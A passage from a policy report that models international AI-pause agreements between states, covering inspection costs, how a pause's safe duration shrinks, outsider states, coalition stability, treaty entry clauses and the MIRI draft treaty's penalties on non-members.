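| Breakout (it advances and its rival doesn't respond) | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race (both advance) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting (it pauses while its rival advances) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspection this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 1.0 each instead of the 2.5 from a joint pause.

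### Strong enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

Suppose inspectors uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and the response window is w months. The chance that they detect the advance within that window is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other state resumes development and the cheating state gets a payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the cheating state gets 3.2.

A state that cheats successfully gains only 0.7 over cooperation, but it loses 1.5 if the cheating is found in time. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter it. With a 12-month window, that requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

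The states must also be willing to pay. In Gan's baseline, inspection costs each of them 27 × m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Writing C, T and R for the payoffs from cooperation, breakout and a contested race, and η for the unit cost of monitoring, a pact is possible if:

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

The left side is the least monitoring that deters a breakout, and the right side is the most that a state will accept. The condition must hold for both states, so the state that is harder to deter sets the minimum and the state that is less willing to accept monitoring sets the maximum. With the baseline payoffs, the condition holds when the response window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. A 12-month window meets the condition easily. Inspection then lowers each state's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, well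 above the 1.0 from racing.

Deterrence also depends on a credible threat to resume the race. A state that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. Greater danger makes cooperation more valuable, but if a contested race carried more than about a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, the state would rather wait. Its rival could then cheat without expecting a restart, however good the inspectors were.

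Deterring a breakout is much easier than reliably catching one. At the minimum level of inspection, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of timely detection would need about 0.19 findings a month, which would cost 5.2, more than three times the entire gain from cooperating. Even in a pact that passes the test, two states will both cheat if each expects the other to, so they still need some of the trust discussed in the previous section.

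Nobody knows what a given rate of findings would cost. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. They estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. These figures suggest that monitoring declared sites would be cheap, but a state planning a breakout might use an undeclared one.

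The inspection needed to find hidden sites is harder to estimate. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the size limit falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more candidates. The research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, has located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Inspectors with legal access should do much better. If they could also track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Substantial uncertainty about covert projects remains, according to Plan A's own research agenda, *Additional research for Plan A*.

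### Why a pause runs out of time

Both states stop improving their AI during the pause, but they keep adding chips and data centres, for example to serve customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 24 months each state has 16 times as much as at the start. Because of diminishing returns, this makes its research only about four times as fast. A follower that cheats in month 24 begins from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but catches the paused leader much sooner.

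In the catch-up model described earlier, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it begins cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins after a year, and 5.7 months if it begins after two. The time falls by less than a factor of four because part of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and extra chips don't speed up copying.

A shorter window requires more frequent findings, which makes inspection more expensive. At month 18, paying for enough inspection leaves each state with 1.04, barely better than racing. At month 24, it would leave each with only 0.70, and both would refuse. The pact is supportable until month 18.9, when the window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months.

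The table gives that last date for different monitoring costs and different delays between a finding and the restart. The planned pause lasts 36 months.

| Monitoring cost | No delay in restarting | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

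At double the cost, the states need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 even at the start. At half the cost, they need 3.45 months. The limit of 31.8 months then depends on the scheduled restart, because after that point the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up. A fixed end date can therefore replace some inspection.

The visible gap between the two states is a poor guide to how safe the pact is, because the gap stays the same while the time to respond shrinks. A fixed detection standard has the same weakness. If the treaty requires inspectors to find a violation within a year, and a violation that begins at month 12 is found ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard but the follower has already overtaken the leader. Faster growth in computing power makes this worse. If computing power doubled every three months, the baseline pact would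 last only until month 10.9.

Members can extend a pact by making cooperation more valuable. Gan considers a clause that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, which inspectors would also check. In the simulations, the clause cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game raises the payoff for cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The states then have less to gain by cheating and are willing to spend more on inspection, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months and the pact lasts until month 25.5. The clause would still extend the pact even if it raised the unit cost of monitoring by up to 27 per cent.

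### Why near-equal rivals have less time

The follower in Gan's model slows down as it catches up because it relies mainly on copying, but a follower with more chips of its own wouldn't slow down. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection, which neither state would pay for at the baseline cost. If inspection cost half as much, the pact could at least begin.

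Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. Against a follower that copies nothing, Gan's formula requires a lead of 11.6 months if the two have equal computing power, 7.3 months if the follower has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. A seven-month lead would therefore fall just short against a rival with half the leader's computing power. Limiting a rival's chip supply could make a pause easier to sustain, but it might also make the rival less willing to sign.

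If the states are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating state ahead, so the pact can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If six months of full-speed progress were enough to secure a lasting advantage, no pact would be possible at the baseline cost. If securing that advantage took 12 months, the pact would last until month 12.4, and if it took 18, until month 22.8.

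Unequal stakes also affect how long a pact can last. Suppose the leader expects 55 per cent of control instead of half, whether both states pause or both race. The follower then gains less from cooperating and more from a breakout, and the pact ends at month 10.8.

### How much depends on the assumed stakes

Gan chose the monitoring cost and the values of survival and control for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the two values. Changing only the risks can drastically alter the result. In Gan's simulations, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game, while cooperation through a 36-month pause carries 2.3 per cent. With those risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat to resume becomes credible after 6.1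 months, and the pact is supportable from then until month 10.4. The game doesn't explain what would keep the states in the pact for the first six months.

If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the threat to resume would be credible from the start, but the states would gain less by cooperating. The pact would last only until month 0.1 at the baseline monitoring cost, and until month 5.3 at half that cost.

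The breakout payoff also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself, even though the follower in the catch-up model still finishes second. The monitoring cost leaves out the secrets that inspection exposes, and the game has no false alarms or renegotiation.

So the payoffs can't establish that the United States and China would accept such a pact, or that it would last 19 months if they did. The claim that the window shrinks is better supported, because it depends on growing computing power and not on what the states value. The window is shorter after 24 months in all of Gan's variations that start with one.

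### Adding a dangerous outsider

Gan's game has only two states. The extension below is this report's own calculation, which keeps Gan's payoffs and adds C, an outsider that continues racing. If C lowers the members' chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.81 when both pause, cooperation is worth 2.23 to each member instead of 2.5. Whether the pact holds depends on how C affects the members' other payoffs.

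| When C adds to the danger | Cooperation | Breakout | Contested race | Waiting | Critical window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 6.9 months |
| Only when both members pause | 2.23 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 12.8 months |
| Whatever the members do | 2.23 | 2.80 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 6.5 months |
| Only when a member advances | 2.50 | 2.80 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 2.6 months |

If C is dangerous only when both members pause, a member can escape the extra danger by advancing. The gain from a successful breakout rises from 0.7 to 0.97, so inspectors need a 44 per cent chance of timely detection, up from 32 per cent. The members are also willing to spend less on inspection, because they gain less from the pact. They need a window of 12.8 months but have only 12, so the pact fails from the start.

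If C lowers every chance of survival by a tenth, the members are just as likely to die under the pact, but the pact holds because breaking it doesn't protect them from C. It lasts until about month 20 or 21, slightly longer than without an outsider. C reduces the whole value of a breakout by a tenth, but part of the gain from cooperation is money saved on development, which C doesn't affect.

The pact is easiest to sustain if C is dangerous only when a member advances, for example because C cuts corners to keep up. With a critical window of 2.6 months, the members could sustain the baseline pause until its scheduled end was too close for a breakout to succeed.

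As in the assurance game, the key question is whether the members' restraint creates the danger. A state with its own strong research programme may reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time whether or not the members pause, but a weaker state may become dangerous only because a long pause gives it time to catch up.

The pact in the second row narrowly fails. If C lowered survival to 0.82 instead of 0.81, the critical window would be 11.9 months, and the pact could begin but would expire almost immediately. Halving the monitoring cost would help much more, cutting the window needed from 12.8 months to 6.4 and allowing the pact to last until about month 21. Making it cheaper for members to inspect each other can thus offset some of the danger from a state that neither can inspect.

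C could damage the pact just as much without causing any accidents. Suppose that when both members pause, C gets 15 per cent of the strategic control they would otherwise have shared, but gets none if either advances. Cooperation would again be worth 2.23 to each member, and the pact would fail in the same way. This may be the more realistic worry when the outsider is a leading rival.

### The argument from hardware guarantees

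In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simpler test and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Secure processors on AI chips, like those in the design Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe, would provide the guarantees.

Aarne and Petrie give cooperation a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. A state has no reason to defect if:

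U × (1 − D) × P < 1

U is the value of winning the race, D is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and P is the chance that the first state to defect wins, assuming no catastrophe. If U is 1.5 and D is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as P is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection would keep P closer to 0.5, because the other state could respond quickly. The limit on P is sensitive to U. If U is 2, P has to stay below 0.56, and D would have to rise to 33 per cent to bring the limit back to about 0.75.

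Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable whatever the value of P once D exceeds 1/U, but the correct threshold from this formula is 1 − 1/U. For a prize of 3, the risk must therefore be above 67 per cent, not 33 per cent. The error doesn't affect the 0.74 figure. Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe may also make the agreement look more stable than it is, as they acknowledge, because a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI.

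This test includes no cost for monitoring, and time affects it only through P. If computing power grows during the agreement, as in Gan's game, P should rise, so an agreement that passes the test at the start could fail it later. But the result for outsiders still holds here. In another original calculation, if C lowers the value of cooperation by a tenth and does not change the value of defecting, the limit on P falls from 0.74 to 0.67. If C lowers both values by a tenth, the limit stays at 0.74.

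Aarne and Petrie compare two uses of the processors. In a verification-based agreement, the processors report what the chips do, and a state that discovers cheating can respond at once with its own chips. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work automatically, and no state can change the rules alone, which prevents a sudden exit. But a state that secretly found a way round the rules could race while its rival's chips stayed locked, so Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable. Such a delay in responding could make a pact much shorter. In Gan's table, one extra month before restarting shortens the baseline pact by about four months. But verification also leaves large stocks of unrestricted chips, which states could use for reckless development as soon as the agreement collapsed.

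The leading state might not join the pact. Aarne and Petrie suggest that joining could be worthwhile even for a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race. With a prize of 1.5, this is true only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 to the leading state and joining is worth 1. The laggard could offer concessions to close this small gap.

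### Planning the exit in advance

If time weakens a pact, its members need to decide beforehand when to loosen the limits and when a state may leave. Finke works through these decisions for a cap on the computing power used to train an AI system. In this hypothetical pact, the members are the NATO states and China, and less capable states are outside.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This combines a fixed term with a test of progress in safety, both of which are imperfect. Everyone can tell when a fixed term has expired, but the date is a poor guide to whether AI has become safer, and developers may use the final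 months to prepare for a race. Progress in safety is a more accurate test, but states may disagree about whether it has been met.

Five years is more than three times as long as Gan's baseline pact lasts. The comparison is loose because a cap on computing power isn't a complete pause, and AI would still improve through better algorithms and data. But cheating could become faster under a cap too, so members would probably need cheaper or more frequent inspections as the five years went on.

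Finke also recommends an escape clause that would let a member leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The clause is mainly a safeguard against a capable state outside the pact, and Finke wouldn't include it if there were no such state. Finke has in mind a state that was far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members who gave notice when construction began would be free of the pact by the time it finished. The notice period leaves no margin if members detect the construction late or if data centres can be built faster.

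General treaty law is a poor substitute for such a clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and governments that had argued about C throughout the negotiations could hardly claim that C's progress was unforeseen.

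Members would also need a quicker procedure for responding when another member cheats. If they had to give four months' notice before restarting, Gan's baseline pact would be supportable only until about month 4, instead of month 18.9.

A well-designed escape clause could save the pact that failed in the extension with an outsider. If members could resume before C became a serious threat, they would avoid some of the danger created by their restraint. Raising their chance of survival under the pact from 0.81 to 0.85 would cut the critical window from 12.8 months to 9.8 and let the pact last until about month 8. But a member that simply wanted to race could use a vague clause as an excuse, and Finke rates clauses about extraordinary events low on verifiability. Members could reduce this problem by tying the clause to something they could all observe, such as C completing a data centre large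 enough for a training run at the cap.

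## How many states must join, and what draws in the rest

An escape clause helps members cope with an outsider, but they would usually prefer that it join. Whether it does depends on what it gains by staying out. Members also need to know how many states must join before the agreement achieves anything. Environmental economists have studied this problem for decades, because a country that refuses to cut its pollution still benefits when its neighbours cut theirs.

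### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

A coalition is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* adds that the agreement must be profitable for its members. If there are two rival coalitions, stability also requires that no member of one wants to switch to the other.

Stability matters because no higher authority can force a state to keep a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that last only if staying in serves each member's interests, and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share a resource. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) used a prisoner's dilemma with many players to prove the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation.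 What counts as small depends on the problem, since three countries can be too many for some problems and 200 few enough for others.

In a made-up example, ten identical states can each hold back from a dangerous technology. Each state that holds back gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. A state that holds back alone therefore has a net loss of 2.5, but if all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 6.5.

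A paper published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains that models of this kind commonly assume that members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider decides for itself. Three members wouldn't hold back, because each would lose 0.5 by doing so. Four members would, because each would gain 0.5. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop holding back and nobody would gain anything. But a fifth state would stay out, because it gets 4 by doing so and only 1.5 by joining.

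| Members already in the pact | Next state joins | Next state stays out | Next state stays out and pays a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 6 |

The pact therefore stops at four members, who gain 0.5 each while the six outsiders gain 4 each. Together the ten states gain 26, compared with 65 if they all held back.

When states lose more by restraining themselves, the stable pact is larger but less useful. If restraint loses a state 9.5, all ten join, because the other nine would abandon the pact if one left, but each has a net gain of only 0.5. If the loss is 1.5, only two states join, although full cooperation would give every state a net gain of 8.5.

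Real agreements often have many more than four members. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, reports that the average environmental agreement has 25 countries and that more than three quarters of these agreements have over five. But the members of a large agreement don't necessarily give up much. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, for example, 35 countries committed to cutting their emissions by an average of only 5 per cent from 1990 levels.

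States may also look further ahead than the example assumes. In *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, governments predict how others will respond to their membership decisions. With this foresight, a pact of eight of the ten states is also stable. If one of the eight left, three more would follow, and the first to leave would get 4 instead of the 4.5 it had as a member. The pact is stable only if those three would leave quickly, before the first state gained much from free riding.

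### How a penalty tips the rest in

In the example, staying out is always worth 2.5 more than joining, because a state that joins loses 3.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint. A penalty of at least 2.5 on outsiders therefore makes joining worthwhile. The fifth state joins, then the sixth, and so on until all ten are in and no state is left to penalize.

The penalty for staying out may depend on how many states impose it. Suppose each member can do 0.6 of damage to an outsider, for example by closing its market. Four members can impose a penalty of 2.4, which is slightly too small to make a fifth state join, but a side payment of just over 0.1 would bring that state in. Five members can impose a penalty of 3, so the remaining states join without being paid. An agreement can therefore be stuck at four members even when one small side payment would lead every state to join.

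Penalties also do some harm to the states that impose them. If penalising one outsider lowers each member's payoff by 0.1, four members facing six outsiders lose 0.6 each, which is more than the pact is worth to them. Nine members facing one outsider lose only 0.1 each out of a gain of 5.5. Members might accept the early loss if they expected others to join soon, but outsiders that doubt the members' patience have a reason to wait.

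### Why it matters which states join

The model of ten identical states fits AI poorly, because a few states have most of the chips, researchers and manufacturing equipment. Suppose that restraint by each of two leading states is worth 3 to every state, while restraint by each of the other eight is worth only 0.5. Restraint by all ten is still worth 10, and each state that restrains itself still loses 3.5. The two leaders can now sustain a pact alone. Each gains a net 2.5, and if either left, the other would abandon restraint too. Their pact gives every state a benefit of 6, compared with 4 from the earlier pact of four.

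*Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* finds that some kinds of difference between countries don't change how many sign. Differences between states do matter in AI, because restraint by the leaders removes more of the danger than restraint by others, and because the states that control the supply of chips can penalise everybody else.

Even a few states outside an agreement can be too many if a single failure harms everyone. Suppose six states stay out, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a global disaster. Their combined risk is 26 per cent, and recruiting five of them reduces it to 5 per cent. But if one of the six has a 20 per cent chance and the others have 1 per cent each, recruiting the five safer states only reduces the risk from 24 to 20 per cent.

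In the extreme case, restraint is worth 10 to each state if all ten hold back and nothing if even one doesn't. No state can then benefit from the others' restraint without holding back itself, and each would hold back if it expected all the others to. But a single government that doubted the danger, or valued winning at more than 6.5, could prevent the agreement.

Barrett also assumes that outsiders merely fail to contribute, whereas a rival might speed up when the members slow down. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza show in a model of pollution treaties that outsiders' choices help determine the size of a stable coalition. Suppose each outsider's extra effort reduces every member's payoff by 0.1. A pact of four would then leave each member 0.1 worse off, so it needs a fifth member to begin. A pact of five is stable because the other four would abandon it if one left. An aggressive outsider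 can therefore make a pact harder to start but give its members more reason to stay.

### Minimum-participation clauses

States can avoid committing themselves too early by agreeing that a treaty will enter into force only after enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it. In the ten-state example, a clause requiring all ten to ratify should bring every state in, because each would have to choose between 6.5 and nothing.

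A state might still refuse if it thought the others would go ahead without it. Nine willing states could drop the clause, sign a new treaty and gain 5.5 each, while the state that refused would gain 9. A threat to abandon a treaty if anyone leaves is doubtful for the same reason. Barrett excludes threats that the members would rather renegotiate than carry out when the time came, which is one reason the theory's results are so pessimistic for large agreements.

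If the states do keep to the clause, any one of them can block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it. The list includes all the states known or believed to have nuclear weapons, so the treaty can't take effect until they have all joined. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified, so the treaty is still not in force.

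The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a more flexible condition. It required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. An AI treaty could similarly take effect once its members together held a certain share of the world's AI chips. The United States would probably still have a veto, but a state with few chips couldn't delay the treaty for everyone else.

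### Trade penalties and benefits for members

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, low tariffs could sustain a large club when the carbon price was moderate, but not when it was very high. Similarly, the ten-state example requires a larger penalty when restraint costs more. If restraint cost 9 instead of 3.5, the penalty would have to be at least 8.

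*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a similar idea for AI. An international organisation would certify states that enforced its safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The review also cites evidence that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Trade restrictions might persuade a country that mainly wants to sell AI products to join, but a government that expects AI to decide its military position would probably consider restraint far more damaging than lost exports.

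The Montreal Protocol combined penalties with payments. Members banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and in 1990 they agreed to help developing countries pay to phase the chemicals out. China and India joined soon afterwards, and membership eventually became universal. It is hard to separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the money. Ozone was an easier case than AI, because industry was developing substitutes and no country could gain a strategic advantage by damaging the ozone layer.

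Members of an AI agreement could offer outsiders benefits for joining. Scholefield and colleagues list a joint research laboratory and a share of AI resources and technologies. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests access to the members' computing clusters for socially useful applications, with technical help for poorer countries. Such offers would be most valuable to states that couldn't build the same systems themselves, so they are unlikely to persuade a leading rival to join.

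### Sharing discoveries with a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* considers a bigger offer, in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to race. In the model, two states can do research, and each discovery brings immediate benefits. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches transformative AI, which gives it a lasting advantage and harms its rival. Any state doing research may also cause an accident that harms both states.

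Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, the pact ends permanently and the states follow their own interests, which may mean racing. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, while the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state tests new designs and the other receives only those that have already worked.

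Whether both states accept the pact depends on how many discoveries separate them. In one of the model's worked cases, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both states prefer the pact. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. If the harm from defeat is 1 instead of 4, the pact is impossible at any gap, because the leader has less to fear from a race. In cases like this, the pact works only if the laggard is enough of a threat that the leader would rather share its discoveries than race.

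Paying the laggard in money can fail because the gap grows while the laggard does no research. Eventually the leader no longer fears a race and stops paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before it falls too far behind, so the leader has little reason to pay it at all. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks the pact. But payments are the better choice in some other cases, and can work where sharing doesn't.

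The pact can sometimes work without good inspections. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely or harmful, since it would have to pay for its own research and an accident would expose it. These results come from a preliminary July 2022 draft and hold only for some values of the model's parameters.

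The draft's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Many states without them objected to permanent inequality, so the final text also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of the objectors could probably have built a bomb within a decade, which gave them bargaining power. *The IAEA Solution* acknowledges that it is disputed whether the United States intended such a bargain, and that some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. One of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

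The main difficulty in applying the pact to the United States and China is that whichever country is behind has to let the other win. The pact also lets the leader advance as fast as it likes, so it reduces the number of racers without limiting what the remaining one builds. Members of an agreement to halt frontier AI would have no new frontier discoveries to share, but they could still share older systems and safety methods.

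### What the MIRI draft would do to outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, with detailed rules for states that don't join. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025, and require monitoring of those above 10²². Members would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or harder to monitor.

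Pressure on outsiders would increase in stages:

- **Denial of supplies.** Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also control sales of other advanced chips, a category that includes many used in ordinary electronics.
- **Economic and diplomatic pressure.** If there was credible evidence that a state was pursuing superintelligence, members could restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
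- **Protective actions.** As a last resort, members could sabotage the programme with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. In an emergency they could skip the earlier steps.

The same pressure could apply to a member that cheated. A state taking protective action would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It couldn't use the danger as an excuse to take territory or change a government. The treaty's Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would review each action afterwards.

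Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check how the chips were used. This softens the penalty for staying out but gives members another benefit they could later withdraw. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of AI services developed outside the agreement and restricting members' researchers from helping banned projects abroad. Without that restriction, a few experts could move to a non-member country and take the members' knowledge with them.

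The MIRI team argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" if the members control the chips. American companies design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the main processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed for the most advanced ones, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the necessary memory. If these countries and China joined, outsiders could not easily build a comparable industry, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete.

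This is a good argument about states that can neither buy nor make many chips. In terms of the ten-state example, the founding members would include the states whose restraint matters most, and they could impose a heavy penalty on the rest. But the draft agreement must succeed almost completely, because Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. They hope for at least as much participation as the NPT has. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT, and North Korea built them after leaving it.

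Denying chips also works much better against very large training runs than smaller ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million in 2025, would take 12 days. A run 100 times larger would take them more than three years. But the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, the same 1,000 chips could match the larger run's capability in about two weeks. An isolated outsider would probably improve its methods more slowly, especially if the members stopped publishing theirs, so the lack of chips might hold it back for considerably longer.

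### A major power outside

Scher and colleagues say that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, and Scholefield and colleagues conclude the same about their own proposed treaty. The claim that partial adoption can work therefore doesn't cover the hardest case, in which one of those two countries stays out. The draft doesn't explain how to bring them both in. Scher and colleagues expect political will to appear once leaders understand the danger, and suggest starting with joint declarations, information exchanges and tests of verification methods.

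Even if the United States and China both joined, another major power might find the terms unattractive. Each training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The two countries could also amend the treaty between themselves, without a vote by the other members. This would make the treaty easier to update, but other states would have to accept future rules they can't block. Scher and colleagues leave room to expand the Executive Council and recognise that powerful states will join only if joining serves their interests. A seat on the council might be the most useful thing the founders could offer them.

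The planned penalties are weakest against a powerful state that refuses to join. A permanent member of the Security Council could veto any action against itself, and a large economy could impose trade restrictions of its own. If the state had nuclear weapons, attacking its data centres might start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. The founders would also have limited time to bring in other states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped developing more advanced AI, the next closest developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

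Taiwan raises a different problem, because it is essential to the chip supply but China doesn't recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### Domestic chip production

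Denying chips to an outsider gives it a stronger reason to make its own. In the ten-state example, suppose the denial initially does 4 units of harm, and this falls by 0.5 a year as the outsider's chip industry grows. Joining is worthwhile for three years, until the harm falls below 2.5. If the outsider expects this, it may decide to put up with the early losses and never join.

How quickly this happens depends on who is outside. China already produces some notable AI chips, although the MIRI team says its progress towards a complete modern supply chain is slow. As the main alternative to Western suppliers, China could supply itself and perhaps other outsiders if it stayed out of the agreement, which would weaken the penalty on all of them. To guard against a state that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves, the draft would require the whole Executive Council to agree to transfers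 of manufacturing equipment, even between members.

### Whether coercion hardens rivalry

Threats can make an outsider more hostile as well as more willing to join. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, greater enmity never makes racing states safer, so failed coercion could leave the members facing a more reckless rival. Under the draft, members are not to treat protective actions as provocations or retaliate against them, but this rule wouldn't bind the state under attack, which never agreed to it.

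The threat could also start much earlier than an outsider would consider reasonable. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If members applied this presumption to outsiders, it could justify action against a state that trained a model no larger than ones already in public use in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows where the danger begins, but a government that didn't share their fears might conclude that the members simply wanted to keep it behind.

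The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how members can respond to a state that seeks dangerous technology. Severe sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. Iran stayed in the treaty, but a cyberattack destroyed many of its centrifuges, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks may have delayed Iran's programme, but another government could infer from the two cases that it should get the technology before anyone can stop it. The MIRI team recognises that a state might try this, and that members who doubted they could stop it might abandon the agreement and race too.

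Joining would end the penalties, but a state might still stay out for fear of being trapped afterwards. Under the draft, a member could leave after 12 months' notice, but first it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and manufacturing equipment. It would still face protective actions if it later pursued superintelligence. These terms make sudden exits less dangerous for the remaining members, but they also give a state that is unsure about the agreement a reason never to join, since it would lose its chips if it joined and then left.

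## How members can watch states that have not joined

Members of an agreement need a non-member's consent to visit its data centres, read its records or attach monitoring devices to its chips. Without that consent, they can still learn about its programme by spying, photographing its territory from orbit, putting sensors on their own territory and checking what their own companies have sold to it.

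Some methods need limited consent. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but usually need permission to enter a country's airspace. Electricity records help only if the local power company provides them. If members build a monitoring device into the chips they export, an outsider accepts the device by buying the chips, although it may later try to disable the device.

Satellites also work better when the state being watched has consented to monitoring. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I to New START, let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other equipment, and banned interference. A state that hasn't joined an agreement has made no such promise, so it can build underground or disguise a data centre as a warehouse.

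### The test-ban network

Members can learn a lot about a state without its consent, as the network that monitors the world for nuclear explosions shows. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the network, even though the treaty is not yet in force. In February 2026, 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO 2026).

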